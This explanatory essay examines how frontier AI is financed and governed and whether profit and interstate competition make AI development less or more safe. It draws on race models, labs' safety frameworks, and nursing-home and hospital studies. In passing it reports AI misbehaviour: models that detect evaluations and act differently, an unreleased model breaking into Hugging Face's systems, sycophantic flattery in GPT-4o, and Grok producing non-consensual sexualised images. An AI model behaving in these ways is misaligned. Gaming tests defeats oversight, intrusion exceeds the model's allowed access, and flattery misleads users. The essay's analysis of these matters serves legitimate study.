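# Should AI development be insulated from profit and political competition, and who is accountable for it?

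## How AI development is paid for and governed, and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today that means models that write software, answer expert questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few organisations can train one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from a research institute that tracks the industry, puts five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, and all five are companies or parts of companies. (People in the field use "lab" and "developer" interchangeably for an organisation that trains frontier AI.)

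These companies compete for customers and capital, and they are based in countries that compete for power. Developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and developers in China 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Some people hold that these pressures make the technology dangerous and that its development needs shielding from them. Others hold that profit and competition make AI safe, useful and widely available. The high cost of frontier AI makes the dispute much harder to settle.

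### Why frontier AI needs investors

The largest cost is compute, meaning specialised chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity they use. Developers pay for it once to train a model and again each time a customer uses it. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had total expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025. This included $4.1 billion for training and research compute, $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. The estimate is rough because it relies on press reports of the company's own projections.

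AI companies appear to spend most of their research compute budgets on exploration rather than on the final training of models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of it paid for the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares spent on final training were 22.6% and 12.3%. A rival that learns which ideas worked can in principle skip much of the exploration, so the leading company may not stay ahead long enough to recover what it spent. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show that followers actually save money this way.

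The cost of AI development is also rising fast. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that compounds to about a thousandfold in eight years. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Revenue has grown too, but it does not yet cover the costs. Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months in its November 2026 securities filing. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites this as a sign of how elusive profit remains in the industry. Anthropic's net loss for the same months was about $104 billion, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* traces most of that to accounting changes in the value of notes that investors can swap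 for shares. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which means it spent about two dollars for each dollar it took in. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* points out that the two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only the share it receives and Anthropic books the full price.

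Anthropic is looking for a hundred billion dollars because nearly all the money for a data centre is needed before the first customer pays. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre typically costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Anthropic's operating loss of about 4% of revenue would not by itself require raising so much.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one case. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic announced $50 billion of construction. It did not have to find the cash itself. For the chips, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, a chipmaker that gains from each such deployment, promised to absorb much of the loss on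 $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion it does not back, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%.

Deals of this kind create fixed obligations that companies hope to meet from future revenue. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It owes many of the committed payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. That sale and the private placements alongside it totaled more than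 $107 billion, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

AI developers with rich parent companies still face financial pressure. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet spent $207 billion on capital investment in one quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. After they published their results, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion, according to Financial Times reporting in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

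### Who decides

Formally, a company's shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff who build and test the AI models. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. In an ordinary company, they serve the company and its shareholders, so they give heavy weight to financial returns even when no investor is present.

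AI companies have deliberately altered this chain. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work free of any need for financial return. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the vote on general matters, a special share controlled by the seven founders carries the other 50.1%, and a separate trust elects most of the board. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and can only choose directors who might, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

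Voting may not be the main way to influence a company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and offer competing ones, and sales through their platforms made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Google has also promised to invest a further $20 billion, depending on performance targets, Hindustan Times reported. An investor with such ties has little need of a board seat to influence the company. Staff also have leverage because they are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within days. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, asks whether companies that weaken their shareholders' power have been "solving for the wrong variable".

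Boards have had little visible role in safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the documents in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. Most describe neither a role for the board nor an independent body that can challenge decisions. Only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25% on having a board committee responsible for such risks. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's 2026 filing does list a safety and risk committee. Companies may have practices that their published documents omit, but outsiders cannot hold them to those practices.

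Governments are outside this chain but can intervene in it in several ways. They can compel disclosure. Anthropic had to publish its accounts because US law requires this of any company selling shares to the public. Governments can also legislate on safety. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though China, the European Union and the United States had begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Law officers can intervene in a company's structure. Griffin (2025) recounts in *Who should control AI?* that OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

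Governments also buy AI and can punish their suppliers. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its technology. Courts have since ruled for Anthropic in one case and for the government in another, narrower one. The government used its power against a restriction in this dispute, so more government control does not necessarily mean more caution.

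### Three separate questions

People who argue about all this are often arguing about different things.

1. **Should profit drive the development of frontier AI?** Lévesque observes that the leading companies all started from the thesis that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives, and argues that they resolve any tension in favour of financial interest anyway. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) bets the other way. A hospital or a bank can only use a system as fast as it can defend its decisions afterwards, so the lab that can show who checked its model will sell first. The paper concedes that this works only if buyers, insurers and owners actually ask.

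2. **Should rivalry between states drive it?** *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts companies and "state-like actors" under one heading, as parties to a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. The remedies differ, though. A government laboratory has no shareholders to please and may feel the pull of national rivalry more strongly than a company does.

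3. **Who answers for the results?** This stays open whatever one thinks about profit or states. A charity, a ministry and a listed company can each release a harmful model, and somebody has to be in a position to demand an explanation.

Insulation is any arrangement meant to stop investors' returns or rivalry between states from driving decisions about AI development. It can be partial. For example, a developer that takes investors' money while limiting their votes is protected from a shareholder revolt, but it is still exposed to pressure from investors when it next raises money.

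### One release decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model ready for release. Its testers have checked whether the model could help an amateur break into company networks, and the score is just below the level at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. But the logs contain signs that the model recognised that it was being tested, so the true score may be higher. Better tests would take a month, and a rival will launch in a week.

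Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell that a task is an evaluation, and that companies and governments still base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations.

Waiting the month reduces the developer's profit, because it must keep paying rent on its chips and customers who sign with the rival may not come back. Suppose that launching now is worth $500 million to the developer but adds a 1% chance of attacks that cause $100 billion in damage, and that the developer would bear a tenth of that damage through lawsuits and lost business. The expected damage is $1 billion, of which the developer expects to bear $100 million. Launching therefore leaves the developer $400 million better off and everyone taken together $500 million worse off. The $900 million of expected damage borne by outsiders is an externality, a cost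 or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide.

Benefits spill over too. If a month's earlier access is worth more than $500 million to customers beyond what they pay, the delay is the mistake. Much of the disagreement about profit is about the relative size of these two spillovers, and the chance of a rare disaster is the hardest number to estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies also do too little safety research because it costs a lot up front and benefits others besides the company that pays.

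When the rival is in another country, officials who might have urged patience may come to see a month's lead as a matter of national security, and the chief executive can tell the board that waiting helps a hostile government. Buying out every shareholder would not weaken that argument. If both developers reason this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts back on safety because it expects the other to. The hopeful alternative is a race to the top, in which one developer's safer practice pushes others to match it.

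Somebody also has to approve the launch. The tester who raised the doubt cannot stop it, and the directors may hear of the doubt only afterwards. An external evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims) may have an opinion but no veto. Only the chief executive can clearly stop the launch, but has the most to lose from delay. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that the company's customers ask who checked the system, who could have said no, and who is responsible for the outcome.

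Suppose the company launches, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. "Who is responsible?" can now mean several things:

- **Accountability** is an obligation to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The chief executive is accountable to a board that can dismiss them, and would be even if the launch had gone well.
- **Liability** is a legal obligation to pay for harm or to undergo punishment for it. A court might place it on the company and on no individual, and some areas of law require no proof of fault.
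- **Moral responsibility** concerns who deserves blame, which philosophers usually tie to what a person knew and could control. The tester knew about the doubt but had no power to stop the launch. The directors had the power and did not know.

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The hospital case may not be a true gap, since the chief executive knew and could have waited. It would more easily count as one if the tests had looked sound to everybody.

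Shareholders who push for returns also hold executives to account, which complicates the case for insulation. If a company removes their votes, its chief executive answers to fewer people, unless someone else gains a comparable power to dismiss the chief executive. A clause that lets a cautious executive resist impatient investors also lets a reckless one ignore investors' concerns.

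## How competition for profit can make AI development less safe

In the release decision above, launching early was profitable for the developer because outsiders would bear nine-tenths of any damage. The rival's launch date added to the pressure but was not part of the calculation. Economists who model races to build advanced AI include both damage to outsiders and pressure from rivals, as separate forces.

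One is the **hazard externality**, the part of the extra risk from a developer's speed that falls on others.

Labs are also in a **contest** to lead the market. Suppose three equally advanced labs each have a one-in-three chance of leading. If one gets a year ahead, its chance might rise to 55%, while the chances of the other two fall to 22.5% each. Its gain comes entirely from the other two, since one of the three was going to lead anyway. If the other two then catch up, each lab is back at one in three, but all three have had a year less for safety work.

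### The first race model

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

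The teams also differ from a single cautious builder in how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity (*e*). At *e* = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, *n* teams each choose a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity between them, or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. No team gains by changing its choice alone. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. With half as much enmity, the two teams would choose complete safety.

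This race is more dangerous when each team knows how capable it is. With two teams, that knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, or none if the teams are tied.

The model does not represent time, so it cannot show the value of a month's delay. It also does not distinguish commercial rivalry from other kinds of enmity.

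### Gan's condition for racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between AI labs over time and includes a market for their services. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between research that makes models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses how to split the rest between the other two.

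Every month of the takeoff period carries some risk of catastrophe, by which Gan mainly means losing control of AI. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all the labs stood to gain. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes each later model less dangerous. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the risks of that level.

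The condition compares these effects through *V*, the value of a month. *V* is the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if all the labs slowed together. (Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) Racing labs settle at the speed where

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

- *N* is the number of labs, which is 3 in the main case.
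- *r* is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%, or 3% a year.
- κ (kappa) is the sensitivity of the contest to timing, 0.075 per month. At this value a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, which is where the 55% in the example above comes from.
- π (pi) is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything the labs stand to gain at the end. Gan sets it at one half. The labs keep the other half whoever leads.

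The condition comes from one lab's choice about whether to speed up enough to arrive a month earlier. The lab gains *r* by getting its payoff sooner, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning the prize. Its extra speed adds *V*/*N* to the hazard that every lab faces, but it considers only the danger to its own stake and ignores the danger to the others'. It stops speeding up when *V*/*N* equals the sum of the two gains, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition.

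For three labs, *Nr* is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The hurdle is therefore 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. If a rule sets one pace for every lab, the whole of *V* counts, and the prize drops out because some lab will win it at any pace. Only discounting remains, so the hurdle falls to 0.25% a month, about one thirty-third of the hurdle when labs race.

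The racing labs stop waiting at a point where one more month of delay by all of them would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. None of them will wait that month alone. Under a common rule, they would wait another month even if it lowered the chance from 75% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Gan's main scenarios come out as follows.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
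|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. It looks attractive in the model partly because the stock of chips doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so even a tiny share eventually supports a lot of research. Real investors might not keep paying for those chips. The labs' payoff also leaves out revenue earned along the way, the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, and the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else. The common rule therefore sets the best pace for the three labs' final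 payoff, but the best pace for society could be faster or slower.

### How much the result depends on its inputs

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the source of the 18 months, the 75%, and the assumption that a regime of checked safety arguments would cut the risk to 40%. Gan assumed the discount rate, the prize share, and the split of compute.

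Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose the κ that would produce that split, so the contest's strength is not a measurement either. If a month of delay is worth 8.3% and labs still refuse it, discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75%, and the 7.5% is in effect the remainder that something else must explain. Data on how often customers leave the lab that first reaches a new level of capability would be a more direct test.

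The result weakens as the assumed danger falls. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because a month of delay is then worth less than 0.75% and labs would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for being early. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10%. Those estimates are not specific to a fast takeoff, where the risk should be higher, but a reader who accepts them has much less reason to blame competition.

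Even in the main case, the share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the hazard externality first, so that each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds, cuts the risk to 33%. Ending the contest after that closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Attributing over nine-tenths of the danger to the contest is therefore one of two equally valid accounts. The other attributes 39% to it, and the average of the two is 65%.

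Full publication would remove both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would share the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also change the hazard and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion, so a lab weighing its own gain against its own risk would make the same choice as the group. In the model, research falls to 0.06%, the same level as under the common rule.

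In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, as Gan acknowledges, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Gan's model largely leaves out the help that open findings might give to criminals, because the catastrophe it covers is mainly loss of control. Partial sharing could even backfire if Armstrong and colleagues are right about close races. In their model, two teams that know they are level take no precautions. If labs published last year's findings and kept this year's secret, they would draw level but still have a reason to race for the next advance.

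### More competitors and less safety

Gan's hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% a month with two labs to 10.6% with four. When there are more labs, each has more rivals to take business from, and its own stake is a smaller part of what a catastrophe would destroy. Gan assumes here that total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard to the total, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

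Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion using a different model. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. In Gan's model, each new lab adds its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool, but a more crowded race is more dangerous in both models.

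Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains the reasoning in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result, a "suicide region", with methods that economists use to time investments. This reasoning would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and keep building it, and why some companies ask for rules that would bind them too.

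The effect of more resources on safety also depends on the number of firms. In these models, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can lower the risk of disaster because firms spend some of the money on safety, but when there are many, it raises the risk. Taxing or rationing compute could therefore make a race between two or three developers less safe. The economists suggest combining fewer competitors with support for those that remain, though fewer competitors would also mean higher prices and more concentrated power, which the models don't include.

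### Releasing too early or waiting too long

In the models so far, competition makes AI less safe by encouraging firms to move quickly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a case where firms may have to release a system to learn whether it is safe. Each of two firms can release its system in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. If only one firm releases in the first period, it wins a larger share of the market. An unsafe system may do great harm, but the firm bears only part of that harm and can withdraw the system once the fault is known. The two systems probably share faults, because developers build them in similar ways.

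If private tests are perfect, releasing an AI system early reveals nothing that the tests wouldn't. In the case that Choi and colleagues study, early release also loses money on average, so the two firms together would do best to wait. Each may still release early for fear of coming second. This is more likely when their technology is similar, because if one firm's system turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too, and a firm loses the most by being late when both systems are safe.

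Poor private tests can also lead firms to wait too long before releasing their systems. If two firms' systems share all their faults, each firm can learn whether its own system is safe by watching the other's release, without taking the risk itself. Both would therefore rather not go first, and they may wait even when releasing together would have earned them more.

Competition is most likely to cause premature release when a system is probably safe. As the chance that it is unsafe rises, firms instead wait longer than is best for their joint profit, and at still higher risk, no firm would release early with or without a rival. When the possible harm to society is very large, Choi and colleagues find that society usually does best if nobody releases in the first period, in which case the waiting does not harm the public.

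The firms can also stop some harms by withdrawing an unsafe system. This works for a chatbot with a recurring fault, but not for a model that has escaped its developer's control or that outsiders have already copied, so releasing a system is a poor way to learn about those dangers.

Choi and colleagues also give an exact condition under which a company without rivals would choose the best release date for society. Two ratios must be equal: the harm the company doesn't pay for divided by the harm it does, and its customers' gain beyond the price divided by its profit. In the earlier release example, the first ratio was nine, so the developer's $500 million gain would match society's interest only if customers gained $4.5 billion beyond the price they paid.

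### Safety policies that depend on rivals

If these models are roughly right, developers will probably be reluctant to promise precautions that their rivals do not take. Twelve companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and two of the best known make this reservation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and requires safeguards at each level. Under a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's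 and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

The logic is sound for one company at a time, because if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a second source adds less harm than the first did. The last condition also prevents two developers that both follow it from taking turns undercutting each other, since each would have to keep its standard above the other's. But the clause ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful developer at the frontier, and OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk has risen. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers, among other things, the risk already present from other companies' releases when it assesses any dangerous model.

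OpenAI still used the framework in September 2026, when its *Safety overview* (2026) classified the new GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral promises made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if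 a competitor had already released a similar one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks developers across the industry should provide a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause catastrophe by stealing the model. For its own part, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its AI development, and outside review of its risk reports. It also makes some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

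Anthropic's stated reason for promising less is close to the economists' models. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is unusually direct evidence for the mechanism, since it comes from a developer explaining its own decision. It is weaker evidence that safeguards have got worse. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it also blamed the lack of federal regulation. A company that just wanted more freedom would also have good reason to give this explanation.

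OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 looks less like a pure race. After one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay, including new monitoring that uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitors. Theory allows for some such restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms both pause while their models are only slightly ahead of what safety work can handle. But when OpenAI slowed down, it had just had an embarrassing break-in and its own research systems were exposed, so it was bearing an unusually large share of the risk itself. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks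 after concluding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

Competition for customers can also affect what a developer trains a model to do. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, endorsed users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

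OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the model's flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal weakened another that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users preferred it to the old version in a trial. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the model on the strength of the user data and later called that the wrong decision.

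User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch, so the trial could not catch a fault that users liked. OpenAI's account does not mention a rival's release date, and a monopolist that relied on user ratings could have made the same mistake. The case is better evidence of the risk of seeking customer approval than of the risk of racing rivals.

The episode also supports part of the case for markets. Users noticed the fault, complained in public, and got the old version back within days. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the user numbers looked good. This kind of correction works when customers can see the problem and the company can undo it, but it would do less about risks to people who never use the product.

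### Deaths in nursing homes bought by private equity

Nobody has measured how profit affects catastrophic risk from AI, because no such catastrophe has happened. But researchers have measured the effects of profit-seeking in health care, where customers struggle to judge quality. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to patients when private equity firms bought US nursing homes. These firms raise money from investors to buy companies, often with a lot of debt, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years.

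The purchased homes went on to admit patients with lower health risks, so a plain comparison of death rates would mislead. The researchers instead used how far patients lived from a home owned by private equity. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so living closer to one of these homes makes a stay there more likely, for reasons that should have little to do with the patient's health. For short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, the researchers estimated that going to such a home raised the chance of dying within 90 days by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell after the purchases. An earlier draft of the paper, which estimated a 10% increase, attributed about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years to private equity ownership.

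The estimate applies to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, and the researchers describe private equity's overall effects as nuanced. Most US nursing homes are run for profit, so the study mainly compares one kind of profit-seeking owner with others. How hard owners push for quick returns seems to matter, as well as whether they seek a profit.

AI investors are paying for growth, while private equity firms often cut costs in an established business. But nursing home patients and their families can complain, move or sue, and inspectors check care against written standards, whereas people harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model made possible may never learn which model it was.

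## How profit and competition can make AI safer and more widely used

Patients in a nursing home struggle to judge the care they are buying. Many buyers of AI are better placed. A bank that lets a model answer its customers' questions will soon find out if the model invents account rules, and can switch to another developer. People who defend profit and competition in AI start from cases like this and make four separate claims:

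- Customers pay for reliable systems, so developers earn money by removing faults.
- A serious accident would destroy much of the developer's own value, so its owners have reason to prevent one.
- When one developer finds a better safety practice, its rivals copy it.
- Revenue pays for safety research, and competition brings useful systems to more people sooner and more cheaply.

All of these can be true while the race models are also right, because each claim covers some harms and leaves out others.

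### Customers who pay for reliability

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In its example, the businesses are travel agencies that use a chatbot, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell. In the main version, only the agencies pay for accidents, but the provider still cares about safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

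More training means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. If *S* is the total amount of safety training behind an agency's chatbot, accidents cost the agency *b*/*S*^β per sale. An agency that does some of its own training stops when

*S* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

- *b* measures how costly accidents are.
- β (beta) measures how quickly training reduces them. At β = 1, doubling the training halves the cost.
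- λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of training.
- *A* is the profit an agency gains when its cost per sale falls by one unit.

Competition raises *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. Because this business only moves from one agency to another, agencies that compete spend more on safety than they would if they set their spending together to maximise total profit. With *m* agencies, competition multiplies *A* by (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ), where γ (gamma) runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. With five agencies, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, *A* is 2.3 times as large and each chatbot gets 53% more safety training.

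More competitors do not always mean more safety, though. With the same values, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's preferred amount of training by 17%. Each has a smaller market share and a thinner margin, so it gains less from a given saving on accidents.

The provider has a different problem, which is that it collects only part of the return on its training. The training helps every agency at once, so the return grows with the number of agencies, and if there are enough of them the provider may do so much training that they add nothing. But each agency keeps some of the gain when it bargains over the fee. If the provider charges a flat subscription and captures half the gain, and quadrupling its training only doubles the benefit to the agencies, it does about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would be better off paying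 for more, but they bargain one at a time and none wants to pay for a benefit that its competitors share.

Tsoy considers everyday errors that more training reliably reduces and excludes catastrophic risks. The main model has only one provider, so it provides no evidence on whether competition between frontier developers makes them more careful. It supports the narrower conclusion that businesses which suffer from an AI model's mistakes will pay to reduce them.

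Buyers will pay less for qualities they cannot see, and two reforms of English hospitals show how much this matters. In the 1990s, National Health Service hospitals competed for contracts on price as well as quality, and nobody published their death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that competition shortened waiting times, which buyers could see, but raised death rates after heart attacks. From 2006, patients could choose their hospital and the government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals had to compete on quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that heart attack deaths then fell faster where patients had more hospitals to choose from. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) reached the same conclusion and found no increase in costs.

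The later result is disputed. Pollock and colleagues (2011) objected in the *Lancet* that people having a heart attack do not choose their hospital, so it is unclear how patient choice could have saved them. Defenders reply that competition for planned operations could improve the management of the whole hospital, and that the lack of choice makes heart attacks a good measure, because healthier patients cannot distort the figures by picking better hospitals. The hospitals in these studies had no shareholders, so the studies measure the effect of competition without the profit motive.

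The AI market looks more like the 1990s version. Developers compete on price, and customers can judge a model's speed and accuracy much more easily than whether it would help a stranger commit a crime.

Customers sometimes want AI to do harmful things. In December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The people in the photographs were not the users, so they could not take their business elsewhere. xAI restricted the feature amid a public outcry and government investigations.

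### What a developer would lose in a disaster

Customers complain after a fault appears, but a developer that fears for its own survival has a reason to act earlier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when that fear is enough to slow a race without government help.

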